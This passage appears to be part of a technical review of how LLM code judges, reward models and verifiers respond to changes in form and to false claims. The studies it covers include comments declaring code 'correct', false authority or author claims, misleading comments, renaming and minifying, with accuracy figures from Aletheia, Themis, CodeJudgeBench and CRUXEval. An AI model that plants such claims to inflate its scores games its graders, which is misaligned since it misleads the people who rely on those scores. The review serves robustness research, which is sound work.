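Adding the words "correct code" made every judge more lenient in every language, on both correct and incorrect programs. This is the clearest case of a moved threshold. Average $d'$ rose slightly for five of the six judges and fell by 0.08 for GPT-4o mini.

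Overall accuracy can be misleading here, as the larger Llama's results show. The comment raised its acceptance of correct programs from 52.6% to 79.4% and cut its rejection of incorrect ones from 79.2% to 56.7%. Its overall accuracy rose from 65.9% to 68.0%, even though the comment was the same on every program and so gave no information about which were correct. Accuracy rose because the judge had been too strict and the comment made it more lenient.

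Surprisingly, comments about an expert author had much less effect, even though the templates also include assurances that the code works, such as "guarantees a correct solution". "Correct code" may have more influence because it nearly repeats the verdict requested in the prompt, "correct or incorrect", but Moon and colleagues did not test this.

Comments describing the code's author as a beginner made judges stricter in 95% of cases, with a mean deviation of 5.6 points. These comments also warn of likely errors, so the result doesn't show how judges would respond to the description alone.

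False descriptions, made plausible by reusing terms from the task, did the most harm to the commercial judges. Accuracy changed by 15.3 points on average, and the judges shifted towards rejection in every case but one. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. The judges also became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, with average $d'$ falling by 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

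The judges' written explanations suggest the same thing, although Moon and colleagues give only a few examples. One correct program calculates how long a group of people needs to travel through six cities, given the capacity of each vehicle. After they added a false description, the judge repeated it in its reasoning and used it to justify rejecting the program. Given an incorrect program with a comment vouching for it, the judge reasoned soundly but still gave the verdict "correct". When they renamed the variables in that program, the judge's reasoning went wrong. These examples are consistent with vouching comments mainly changing the judge's threshold for accepting a program, while false descriptions and new names also interfere with its analysis.

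#### Does a larger judge resist better?

Moon and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not necessarily more robust. False descriptions moved GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points and GPT-4o mini's by 16.1. They moved the larger Llama's accuracy by 19.1 points and the smaller Llama's by 11.7.

The Llama comparison doesn't show that the smaller model was more resistant to the false description, because it accepted few correct programs to begin with. In C++, its acceptance rate for correct programs fell from 28.1% without the description to 5.1% with it, a loss of about four fifths. GPT-4o's rate fell from 89.5% to 67.1%, a loss of about a quarter.

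A similar problem affects the two judges that Moon and colleagues added for the 2026 version and tested only on Python. Both are from CodeLlama, a family of models specialised for code. The model with 7 billion parameters had a mean deviation of only 4.1 points because it accepted nearly everything, including 95% of correct programs and 89% of incorrect ones before they were altered. The model with 34 billion parameters had a mean deviation of 18.7 points. With a "correct code" comment at the top, it accepted all of the correct programs and 98% of the incorrect ones.

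### Harder problems and reasoning models

The later benchmark *CodeJudgeBench*, by Jiang and colleagues, uses harder problems than beginner contests do, with solutions by stronger language models, whose mistakes tend to be subtle. It includes two of Moon and colleagues' judges. When choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 58.3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 53.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Reasoning models, which write out a long analysis before they answer, did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 82.0%, and even Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 71.2%.

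More accurate judges were still sensitive to changes in the form of the code. In the version of the benchmark published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Jiang and colleagues also changed variable names and added misleading comments. They evaluated 26 judges, including reasoning models, and report significant instability in all of them. This supports the main finding of Moon and colleagues with different programs and stronger judges, and makes it unlikely that the sensitivity was limited to the GPT-4o generation.

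Comments can also help judges. Jiang and colleagues found that the original comments in these solutions made judges slightly more accurate on average, though the effect varied. Without the comments, RM-R1-14B, a model trained to judge, lost 3.1 points, while Claude 4 Sonnet gained 1.3. When judges saw the full response that contained the code, including the explanation around it, 11 of 12 became more accurate. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the 12. Models wrote these comments and explanations while trying to solve the task, so they were often informative, unlike what Moon and colleagues added.

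### Judging code by different writers

Jiang and colleagues also compared the judges' accuracy on code written by three different models, all labelled by the same kind of tests. When shown code without the surrounding explanation, the 12 judges averaged 79.5% on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored 88.2% and 61.3%.

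Factors other than style may explain much of this gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the stronger writer, so its mistakes may be harder to find. The sets also cover different problems, because each includes only problems that its writer solved in some attempts and failed in others. Jiang and colleagues standardised the scores within each set to remove differences in overall difficulty. The ranking of the judges still changed from one writer to another. QwQ did relatively well on Claude's code, and RM-R1-32B on Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

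They suggest coding style and formatting as possible causes. But the same pattern would appear if the writers made different kinds of mistake, and one judge was good at spotting wrong formulas and another at spotting missed edge cases. Rewriting one model's programs in another's style, with the bugs left in place, would show which explanation is right. Without that control, the differences between writers are only weak evidence that judges respond to form.

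One advantage of preference studies is that style is a legitimate part of what they measure. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested how well 13 judges predict which code or answer a developer prefers. Even the best were only 6% to 18% above chance. In chat-based programming, the judges preferred longer explanations than the developers did. We can't conclude anything about correctness from this, but a preference for length would also fit Gemini 2.0 Flash's leniency towards long names and heavy padding.

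Style affects how well language models do on coding benchmarks, as well as how they judge code. *The Stylistic Blind Spot* (2026) rewrote coding benchmarks in various styles and found that scores changed by between a 14.92% drop and a 7.51% rise, enough to alter the ranking of the models.

### Results that point the other way

In April 2026, Gheyi and colleagues tested newer judges on the 226 faulty refactorings described earlier and found almost no effect of form. Each judge received a short Java program before and after the refactoring, and had to say whether the new version failed to compile, behaved differently or behaved the same. If it answered that the behaviour had changed, it also had to write a unit test that gave different results on the two versions, or the answer counted as wrong.

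OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 93.8% right with its reasoning switched off, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from the same company, got 80.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only one case.

Gheyi and colleagues then added one harmless element to each original program, either a comment or an unused field, variable, import or class. GPT-5.4's accuracy went from 93.8% to 94.2% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 80.5% to 80.1%.

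Their lists of errors show how many individual answers changed. GPT-5.4 made 14 errors before the additions and 13 after, with 10 in common, so 7 of its 226 answers (3.1%) switched between right and wrong. Two runs on unchanged code differed on 2.7% of answers. For GPT-OSS-20B, 19.9% of answers switched, against 15.5% between two runs on unchanged code. Nearly all of the switching was therefore random variation between runs. GPT-OSS-20B may have been slightly sensitive to the additions, but ten extra switches in 226 answers are too few to be sure.

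This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 ignores a little clutter in short programs. It is much weaker evidence of invariance in general, for several reasons:

- Gheyi and colleagues did not rename anything, and their comments did not vouch for the code or misdescribe it.
- They changed only the program before the refactoring, while the faulty program stayed as it was.
- All 226 refactorings were faulty, so a judge that became stricter would have appeared to improve. They also tested 50 correct refactorings, of which GPT-5.4 accepted 48 and GPT-OSS-20B 43, but without the additions.
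- The original programs averaged 11 lines, and showing the judge both versions tells it where to look for the fault.

The other contrary result comes from *The effort halo*, a blog post by Faros AI, a company that sells software for evaluating coding models. The post describes an audit of the company's own judge, which scores patches from 0 to 1 against a checklist of requirements written for each task. All of the patches in the audit had failed their tests. Adding neutral comments changed the average score by −0.009, and adding comments that claimed the patch was correct and complete changed it by +0.003. Neither change was distinguishable from zero.

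The company also tested scaffolding, meaning supporting code such as logging and error handling. A language model added about nine logging lines, four error handlers and five comments to each of 149 failed Python patches, without repairing the faulty logic. The average score fell by 0.05 for these patches, by 0.07 for JavaScript and TypeScript patches, and by 0.03 for Go patches.

The fall may be justified, because the largest reductions were on checklist items about keeping the patch within its intended scope, and scaffolding does enlarge a patch. Logging also produces output, so adding it doesn't strictly preserve behaviour.

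Faros AI had expected added logging and comments to raise a patch's score, because models whose failed patches scored too highly also tended to write more logging (a correlation of 0.71) and more comments (0.50). The experiment showed that adding these features does not raise the score, so correlations across models can be misleading about a judge's preferences. Failed patches still scored differently depending on which coding tool had produced them, even with the same underlying model. The company attributes this to overall coding style, but it inferred this by ruling out other explanations, and some tools may also produce failed patches that are closer to working.

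| Study | What the judge sees | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | A task and one program | Long random names | More lenient, with slightly less discrimination |
| Moon and colleagues | A task and one program | "correct code" | Much more lenient |
| Jiang and colleagues | A task and competing solutions | New names, misleading comments | Unstable verdicts |
| Gheyi and colleagues | A program before and after refactoring | Unused code or a comment | Almost no change |
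| Faros AI | A patch and a checklist | Comments claiming correctness | No measurable change |
| Faros AI | A patch and a checklist | Logging and error handling | Slightly lower scores |

Most of these results are compatible because the studies made different changes. A false description gives a judge a reason to change its verdict that an unused import does not. The results conflict on endorsements of the code in comments, which had a large effect on Moon and colleagues' judges and none on the vendor's.

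Newer models may have learned to ignore such comments, or a checklist may help by directing the judge to specific requirements. The audit may also have missed an effect, because a judge that scores failed patches at around 0.8 has little room to score them higher. A test could separate the first two explanations by giving one recent judge the same programs and comments, once with a checklist and once with a plain request for a verdict. Including correct programs would also show whether the comments shift the judge's threshold.

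## How trained reward models and verifiers hold up

The judges in those studies were mostly prompted general-purpose models. Developers train most code-specific reward models and generative verifiers to agree with test results, so these trained judges might depend less on names and comments.

### Turning test results into training data

Zhu and colleagues trained their reward model, CodeScaler, on solutions saved from another training run. In that run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code for 24,000 contest problems with reliable tests. Its solutions varied widely in quality because the model was improving. Each training pair for CodeScaler consisted of a preferred program, which passed every test, and a rejected program, which failed at least one. CodeScaler learned from these pairs with the pairwise formula given earlier. On solutions from the same run, it scores a correct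 program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time, and the average score is 10.94 for correct solutions and 3.77 for incorrect ones.

Generative verifiers learn from a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. Venkatkrishna and colleagues had their model answer each question 16 times. For an answer with reward $R_i$, training adjusts the model in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

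If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.7 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets about −0.6 and becomes less likely.

In both methods the judge has to predict the test result from the text, so it can still learn the accidental patterns described earlier. Suppose 60% of the correct solutions in a training set have a docstring, but only 40% of the incorrect ones do. If docstrings occur independently in the two programs of a pair, only the correct program has one in 36% of pairs, and only the incorrect program has one in 16%. A reward model that could detect only docstrings would minimise its loss by adding $\ln(36/16) \approx 0.81$ points for a docstring, and it would rank 60% of pairs correctly (counting ties as half). A model that also learned to follow the logic might keep this bonus, but the bonus would decide fewer cases, mostly the close ones.

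Zhu and colleagues' method could create such a pattern. A model's style may change during training while its solutions improve, so if a pair contains an early solution and a late one, features of the later style will predict correctness. Zhu and colleagues also added pairs in which the rejected program solves a different problem. This teaches the judge to check that the code fits the task, but it may be able to do so from the variable names alone.

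The verifier's reward has a similar weakness, because it depends only on the final choice. A verifier that picks the tidiest of five programs and happens to be right gets the same reward as one that traced the code correctly.

Zhu and colleagues argue that CodeScaler has learned functional correctness rather than the syntax of one language, because it also works outside Python. When it picked the best of eight solutions, the success rate rose from 26.8% to 34.8% in Java and from 28.0% to 33.2% in C++. But Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general-purpose reward model, reached 32.9% in both languages. The results below show that false claims about code mislead Skywork far more easily than they mislead CodeScaler, so working across languages is weak evidence that a judge ignores surface form.

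### An adversarial set made of claims

Venkatkrishna and colleagues designed *Aletheia* to test how well verifiers judge code unlike their training data. They trained the verifiers on 50,000 of the easy lists, all written by the weaker models. The test lists use different programming problems, so a verifier cannot succeed by memorising solutions.

One test set resembles the training data, and Venkatkrishna and colleagues made an adversarial version of it by editing its programs so that the incorrect ones look better or the correct one looks worse. To choose the edits, they tried twelve on reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that had not been trained as verifiers. Each model chose between a correct and an incorrect program before and after an edit. The *bias influence ratio* is the share of changed choices that moved to the incorrect program, so a ratio of 0.5 means that equally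 many moved to the correct one.

| Edit | Edited program | Type | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the code is incorrect | Correct | Claim | 0.76 |
| Calls it the competition's reference solution | Incorrect | Claim | 0.73 |
| States that the code is correct | Incorrect | Claim | 0.72 |
| Comments point to a nonexistent error | Correct | Claim | 0.71 |
| Names an experienced developer as author | Incorrect | Claim | 0.64 |
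| Names a junior developer as author | Correct | Claim | 0.63 |
| Obfuscates the names | Correct | Form | 0.56 |
| Says most developers prefer it | Incorrect | Claim | 0.54 |
| Says few developers prefer it | Correct | Claim | 0.53 |
| Says the judge wrote it | Incorrect | Claim | 0.52 |
| Minifies the code | Correct | Form | 0.51 |
| Adds "illusory complexity" | Incorrect | Form | 0.44 |

The six edits with the highest ratios went into the adversarial set, and all six are claims about the code or its author. The dataset's page, *Aletheia-Adv*, describes them as authority references, self-declared correctness and misleading comments. Accuracy on this set therefore measures resistance to false claims, not invariance to renaming, minifying or padding.

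Judges may still respond to renaming and minifying despite the low ratios, because the ratio is the share of changed choices that moved towards the incorrect program, not the number that changed. If minifying reversed 200 choices in 1,000, half in each direction, its ratio would be 0.5, the same as for an edit that reversed only four, two each way. Renaming moved choices towards the incorrect program somewhat more often than away from it, with a ratio of 0.56, and 0.60 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Leaving these edits out made sense for building a hard test, but it means the test doesn't show how the trained verifiers respond to them.

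### What reasoning length does for robustness

Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers of three sizes, each size under three different limits on tokens written per answer. Guessing scores 32.1%. The last column shows how much of its advantage over guessing each verifier kept despite the false claims.

| Verifier | Token limit | Ordinary lists | Adversarial lists | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
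| 14B | 16,384 | 88.0% | 83.7% | 92% |
| 14B | 8,192 | 78.4% | 65.7% | 73% |
| 14B | 4,096 | 73.2% | 58.1% | 63% |
| 7B | 16,384 | 74.8% | 65.0% | 77% |
| 7B | 8,192 | 65.0% | 52.0% | 61% |
| 7B | 4,096 | 59.5% | 44.0% | 44% |
| 1.5B | 16,384 | 49.6% | 41.0% | 51% |
| 1.5B | 8,192 | 46.8% | 38.1% | 41% |
| 1.5B | 4,096 | 42.7% | 31.2% | None |

The best verifier did almost as well on adversarial lists as on ordinary ones, but the smallest one with the shortest limit did slightly worse than guessing. Each of these verifiers gave a usable answer about as often on both kinds of list, so unfinished answers do not explain the losses.

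More accurate verifiers also tend to be more robust, so longer reasoning might improve robustness only by raising accuracy. A comparison of two verifiers with similar ordinary accuracy suggests that it also helps in other ways. The 7B verifier with the longest reasoning limit scores 74.8% on ordinary lists and 65.0% on adversarial ones, while the 14B verifier with the shortest limit scores 73.2% and 58.1%. The smaller model, with more room to reason, was misled less by false claims. One plausible reason is that a long analysis can work through what the program does, so the verifier relies less on comments.

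However, at 14B, a training step with the longest reasoning limit used over four times as much compute as one with the shortest. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of more training compute.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't help if the token limit is too tight. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also trained ordinary instruction-following models to explain briefly before choosing, with the 4,096-token limit. The 7B version scored 57.7% on ordinary lists, slightly below the reasoning model with the same limit, but 52.2% on adversarial lists, compared with that model's 44.0%. The two started from different versions of the base model, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the result goes against the common view that reasoning models are automatically harder to bias.

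### Fresh answers and wrong answers

Two other ingredients of the training are expensive. *On-policy* training has the verifier learn from answers it has just written, so the model must keep generating new ones. Training on negative examples means using the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed each in turn, using the longest token limit. These are the 14B results:

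| Training | Ordinary lists | Adversarial lists | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.0% | 83.7% | 4.4 |
| Answers refreshed every four steps | 83.8% | 73.5% | 10.4 |
| Stored answers only | 82.6% | 71.1% | 11.5 |
| Right answers only | 75.6% | 62.0% | 13.5 |

Compared with training on stored answers, the full method gained 5.5 points on ordinary lists and 12.6 on adversarial ones, so ordinary accuracy understates its benefit. It also used about five times as much compute per step. Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that the extra compute is worthwhile only if the verifier will be used on code with misleading edits or code by more capable writers.

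This is probably because stored answers come from models before the training, so they contain few of the mistakes that the verifier makes as it improves. Learning only from right answers has a different flaw, because it reinforces any reasoning that reached the right program, even if it relied on an irrelevant cue, and never penalises the same reasoning when it fails.

The effect on robustness is much less clear in smaller models. At 7B, adversarial edits lowered accuracy by 9.8 points with the full method, 10.8 with stored answers and 11.6 with right answers only. Removing either component made these verifiers less accurate on both kinds of list but not much more sensitive to the edits. At 1.5B, training on stored answers failed, and the model gave a usable verdict only 43% of the time. Venkatkrishna and colleagues didn't have the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds,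 so differences of a few points between methods may be due to chance, though the gap of more than 12 points at 14B is less likely to be.

On lists of programs written by larger models, the best verifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 83.7%, about as much as it fell with false claims in comments. These lists kept the same range of pass rates, but style and the kinds of mistake changed together. Subtle bugs lowered accuracy much more, to 66.8% on lists where the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests. The gap was smaller with the shortest token limit, where the 14B verifier lost 18.7 points to subtle bugs and 15.1 to false claims.

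The adversarial figures also describe a worst case, because every edit favours the incorrect program. In real code, some claims of correctness are true. A hypothetical judge might rank 88% of plain pairs correctly, but only 75% when a claim of correctness always favours the incorrect program. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, the same claim in favour of the correct program would raise its accuracy to about 95%. If claims favoured each program equally often, its accuracy would average 85%, only three points below the plain-pair figure. The worst case still matters more for a judge that supplies rewards.

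### Reward models on the same edits

Paul and colleagues tested *Themis*, their own family of reward models, and models from other developers on the adversarial programs. The reward models chose between one correct and one incorrect program, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

*Themis* was trained first on about 110,000 general preferences, then on more than 350,000 pairs of programs in eight languages. Some pairs come from programming contests, and others match a language model's program with a copy containing a planted bug. Many come from GitHub commits that changed one file for a single purpose, such as fixing a fault. Several language models, rather than a test suite, confirmed the purpose of each commit, so only part of the training signal came from running code.

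The commits control for style better than separate contest solutions do, because two versions of one file usually share an author, a layout and most identifier names. A model therefore has to rely on the edit to tell them apart. The same is true of planted bugs.

The training loss adds two terms to the pairwise one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(c^+) - r(c^-)\big) - \lambda \log p(c^+ \mid q) + \mu\big(r(c^+) + r(c^-)\big)^2.$$

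The $\lambda$ term keeps the model able to write the preferred program, which discourages it from losing what it had learned about code. The $\mu$ term pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero, which makes the zero point more comparable between tasks. Neither term trains the model to give equivalent programs equal scores. Removing both terms lowered the 8B model's accuracy on ordinary correctness pairs from 91.8% to 89.4%, but Paul and colleagues did not measure the effect on adversarial pairs.

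These are results for some of the models they tested:

| Reward model | Training focus | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial, Python | Adversarial, C++ | Adversarial, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-32B | Code | 94.3% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 82.1% |
| Themis-8B | Code | 91.8% | 74.5% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| CodeScaler-8B | Code | 87.4% | 75.4% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Code | 73.7% | 64.8% | 62.4% | 65.3% |
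| AceCodeRM-7B | Code | 82.5% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | General | 87.3% | 57.7% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Nemotron-70B | General | 88.8% | 55.9% | 63.5% | 62.1% |
| Athene-8B | General | 82.1% | 47.0% | 50.9% | 44.5% |

Themis-32B scored 83% at picking the better of two programs, while the best 14B verifier scored 83.7% on the harder task of picking the best of up to five. Under the bell-curve model, a judge that ranks 83% of pairs correctly would choose correctly from *Aletheia*'s mix of lists only about 71% of the time. The verifier therefore seems more robust, though it may write thousands of tokens per verdict, while the reward model needs only one pass per program.

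#### Reading the gap between the two benchmarks

False claims may explain only part of Nemotron-70B's fall from 88.8% to 55.9%, because the two benchmarks contain different code. The ordinary pairs cover eight languages and are mostly human-written, with bug fixes from GitHub, planted bugs in short exercises and contest submissions. Language models wrote the adversarial programs, all for contest problems. Nemotron-70B might have scored poorly on those problems even without the added claims. Scoring the same pairs before and after the edits would test this directly. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did this for their verifiers, but Paul and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

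Paul and colleagues report a partial substitute. They had each reward model rank 40 unedited solutions per contest problem, written by language models, and measured how well the ranking matched the test results. In Python the median correlation was 0.30 for Nemotron-70B, 0.39 for Skywork-V2-8B and 0.44 for CodeScaler-8B. Nemotron-70B was therefore weaker on unedited contest code too, which probably explains some of its drop. Skywork-V2-8B ranked unedited solutions nearly as well as CodeScaler-8B and matched it on ordinary pairs, but scored 18 points lower on the edited Python pairs. Problem difficulty cannot easily explain that gap, so the claims are the more likely cause.

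The smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 44.3% in Python and 42.7% in Java. A judge that could not follow the code would be right about half the time, so these lower scores also suggest that the claims were drawing the model towards the incorrect programs.

#### Does training on code help?

Every code-specific model in the table, even AceCodeRM-32B, which has the lowest ordinary accuracy, beats every general one on the adversarial Python pairs. General reward models learn from people's preferences between answers, and people may often prefer an answer that sounds authoritative. In CodeScaler's training data, by contrast, one model wrote both the correct and the incorrect solutions, and it probably described both with similar confidence. Confident comments should therefore have predicted little about correctness, so training is unlikely to have rewarded them much.

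This argument does not extend to every change of form. If the training programs never included minified code, training did not push the judge to score it fairly. Judges trained specifically on code also differ from one another, with a gap of about 12 points in Python between CodeScaler-8B and AceCodeRM-7B. AceCodeRM's looser labels, which counted a pass rate above 80% as correct, may not fully explain the gap. When Zhu and colleagues trained a CodeScaler variant with a 70% cutoff, average success at picking one of eight solutions fell only from 42.9% to 42.4%.

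Themis's score on adversarial Python pairs also rises with model size, from 53.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 83.0% at 32 billion. At 8 billion, Themis and CodeScaler score about the same, so the broader training data gave Themis no clear advantage against false claims at that size.

Paul and Gurevych co-wrote both *Aletheia* and *Themis*, which creates a possible conflict of interest because the team behind the top-scoring model knew the test well. Nothing suggests that they tuned the model to the test, and a separate team's model did equally well at 8B. But an evaluation by outsiders would be stronger evidence, especially for the 32B result.

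*Themis* may also have trained on some of the problems in *Aletheia*. Its training data included part of CodeNet, a collection of contest submissions that also fed into CodeContests, the source of *Aletheia*'s problems. Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept training and test problems apart for their own verifiers, but overlap could still skew the comparison between reward models.

Good results on contest code may not carry over to other code. Paul and colleagues found that most existing reward models did substantially worse on bug fixes from GitHub commits than on contest programs. Neither adversarial test covers code that is hard to run.

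### Changes to form alone

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models with edits that came closer to changing only the code's form. They minified both Python programs in a pair, or added "# bad" to every line of both. They also made a harsher edit, adding "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the incorrect one.

Another edit appended the incorrect program to the end of the correct one, and the correct program to the end of the incorrect one. The added code never runs because it comes after a `return`. The two texts now contain the same lines in a different order, so a judge can't tell them apart by which words and symbols appear. It has to work out which `return` the program reaches first.

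Wu and colleagues' 28 edits also cover chat, maths and safety, and accuracy across them often fell below guessing. The most accurate of seven reward models on unedited text lost first place under 18 of the edits. For a reward model they trained themselves, average accuracy on code and maths questions fell from 86.6% to 65.9%. Paraphrasing lowered it by only 4.9 points, so most of the drop came from other edits. Some of those swapped the answer formats of maths solutions, and the model was trained on general conversations, so the result is weak evidence of how much minifying would affect a judge trained on code.

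Zhu and colleagues' results on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, give some idea of how style affects these models. RM-Bench presents right and wrong answers in plain and elaborate styles, which vary in length and formatting. CodeScaler-8B ranked 92.5% of pairs correctly when the right answer was more elaborate, 87.9% when the styles matched, and 71.8% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The gap between best and worst is 20.7 points, compared with 24.8 for Skywork-V2-8B. These figures combine code with chat, maths and safety questions, but CodeScaler's advantage over Skywork is much smaller here than on the adversarial Python pairs, so a judge that resists false claims may still be sensitive to style.

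## Whether a judge follows what the code does or reads how it looks

A changed verdict shows that form affects a judge, but not how. Two simple hypotheses mark the extremes. Under the *behaviour hypothesis*, the verdict depends on the code only through what the program does:

$$J(\text{task}, \text{code}) = f\big(\text{task}, B(\text{code})\big),$$

where $B$ is the map from inputs to outputs. Under the *form hypothesis*, the verdict depends on how the program looks:

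$$J(\text{task}, \text{code}) = g\big(\text{task}, S(\text{code})\big),$$

where $S$ is the program's surface form, here including familiar constructions. $S$ has to leave out the exact logic. The full text of a program determines its behaviour, so a function of the full text could describe either kind of judge.

The grid of forms and correctness described earlier separates the two. A judge that follows behaviour accepts the correct program in every form and rejects the faulty one in every form. A judge that reads form gives a correct program and its faulty twin the same verdict, because a planted bug changes only a few characters, but its verdict changes with the names or the layout. Real judges probably fall between these extremes, and they can do so in two ways. These invented acceptance rates show the patterns:

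| Judge | Ordinary, correct | Ordinary, faulty | Minified, correct | Minified, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows behaviour | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Reads form | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Adds a bonus for form | 95% | 30% | 70% | 5% |
| Traces only familiar code | 90% | 10% | 60% | 40% |

The judge that adds a bonus has the same $d'$ (2.17) in both forms, and only its threshold moves. The judge that can trace only familiar code loses discrimination, with its $d'$ falling from 2.56 to 0.51. Gemini 2.0 Flash's leniency towards heavily padded programs looks like a bonus for form. False descriptions also reduce the commercial judges' discrimination somewhat.

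### Why accuracy on ordinary code cannot decide

Suppose half the programs in a set are tidy, and 80% of the tidy ones but only 20% of the untidy ones are correct. A judge that accepts tidy code and rejects the rest is right 80% of the time, as is a judge that traces every program but misjudges one in five. If a tester chooses programs so that half of the tidy ones and half of the untidy ones are correct, the first judge's accuracy drops to 50% and the second's stays at 80%. The correlation between tidiness and correctness is probably weaker in real code, but a judge can combine many weak cues.

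Names cause a particular problem because they describe what the author meant the code to do. When code works, reading the name and tracing the logic lead to the same answer. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, give an example where they lead to different answers. A Java method called `belowZero` adds up a list of account operations and returns true if the balance ever drops below zero. Microsoft's small model phi-2 summarised it correctly. When the researchers deleted the check, so that the method returned true after the first operation whatever the balance, phi-2 still described a test for a sum below zero. A judge that read code this way would accept both versions.

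In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues tested four code models, including GPT-3.5, for invariance and discrimination on tasks such as summarising code. The models did better on invariance, as the form hypothesis predicts for small edits, but these models are now old.

### Predicting what a program outputs

A judge can assess code by its behaviour only if it can work out what the code does, so predicting a program's output is a useful test of that skill. A common benchmark is CRUXEval, a public set of 800 short Python functions. The model receives a function and an input and must state the exact output. A model that can do this may still not trace the code when prompted only for a verdict.

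Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on these functions and on two kinds of rewrite. One kind changed the structure by swapping operands or blocks, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, or adding dead code. The other replaced every name with a common but irrelevant one from popular Python projects. In two further tests, they left the code unchanged and either supplied new inputs or used a longer prompt with instructions to consider types and exceptions (the errors that stop a Python program).

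| Model | Original | New inputs | Longer prompt | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 79.6% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.1% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

(The columns for new inputs and the longer prompt cover 684 functions, on which the original scores were within half a point of those shown.)

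GPT-5.2 lost 23 points under both kinds of rewrite, and Spiess and colleagues describe it as more sensitive to surface changes than Gemini 3 Pro. But it lost about as much when the code stayed the same (20 points with new inputs and 23 with the longer prompt), so the drops under rewriting are weak evidence that it judges code by its form.

The original 99% is the odd figure. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) used a different prompt and reports only 86.0% for GPT-5.2 on the unaltered functions. GPT-5.2 may have memorised answers to a public benchmark, although memorised answers should carry over to a new prompt when the function and input are the same. An unnoticed difference in the baseline run would also produce this pattern.

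The other two models are better evidence, since neither new inputs nor the longer prompt affected them much. GPT-5 Nano lost 9 points to restructuring and 3 to renaming. Gemini 3 Pro lost 3 points to restructuring and less than 1 to renaming, which could be chance. So form matters, but much less than the GPT-5.2 figures suggest.

A model that traces code faithfully might still do worse on restructured code, because some rewrites give it more to keep track of. Across the 14 models, accuracy was 59% on runs with at most one loop decision and 34% on runs with more than 27. Renaming changes none of the execution steps, so it is a cleaner test than restructuring of whether a model relies on appearance.

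GPT-5 Nano predicted 97% of outputs correctly, but it got every tested input right for only 83% of the programs. The second figure is more relevant to judging, because a verdict on correctness covers every input. Models also overlooked crashes that they were able to predict. Gemini 3 Pro identified the right exception in 49% of crashing runs with the standard prompt, which doesn't mention exceptions, and in 98% when the prompt included an instruction and an example about them. A judge that likewise assumes the code will run to the end would miss some bugs.

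#### A study with much larger effects

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska applied five kinds of rewrite to CRUXEval and to 479 contest programs from LiveCodeBench, another public benchmark. One was loop unrolling, which moves the last one or two rounds of a loop into separate statements after it. These are some of the LiveCodeBench results:

| Model | Original | Renamed | Unrolled | Share of original score kept after unrolling |
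|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 38.6% | 46.8% | 9.4% | 24% |
| SemCoder (7B) | 48.0% | 62.4% | 15.2% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 62.6% | 76.6% | 18.4% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 29.0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 68.1% | 29.6% | 30% |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models lack a stable grasp of what code does, but the last column gives reason to doubt that. All nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, whether they started near 33% or at 100%. This would happen if the rewriting tool could unroll a loop in only about 30% of the programs and the rest counted as failures. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't explain how they counted programs that a rewrite could not change.

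The gains from renaming may have a similar explanation. The tool made up to two renamed versions of each program. If one right answer out of two counted as a success, a model that is right 62.6% of the time would score 86% with two independent attempts, so Qwen2.5-Coder's rise to 76.6% need not mean that the new names helped. Gemini 3's drop of 32 points is harder to explain, but it is much larger than the loss of under one point that Spiess and colleagues found for Gemini 3 Pro on CRUXEval.

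Their study of the models' reasoning doesn't depend on these counts. Experts read the explanation for each correct answer on the unaltered contest programs, without knowing which model wrote it. Half of the correct answers from Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, were based on flawed reasoning, as were 10% of Qwen2.5-Coder's. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 the share was 0.2%. Both models may have seen the benchmark in training, and a written explanation doesn't prove how a model reached its answer. Still, the explanations show that recent models can describe a program's execution accurately when the task requires it.

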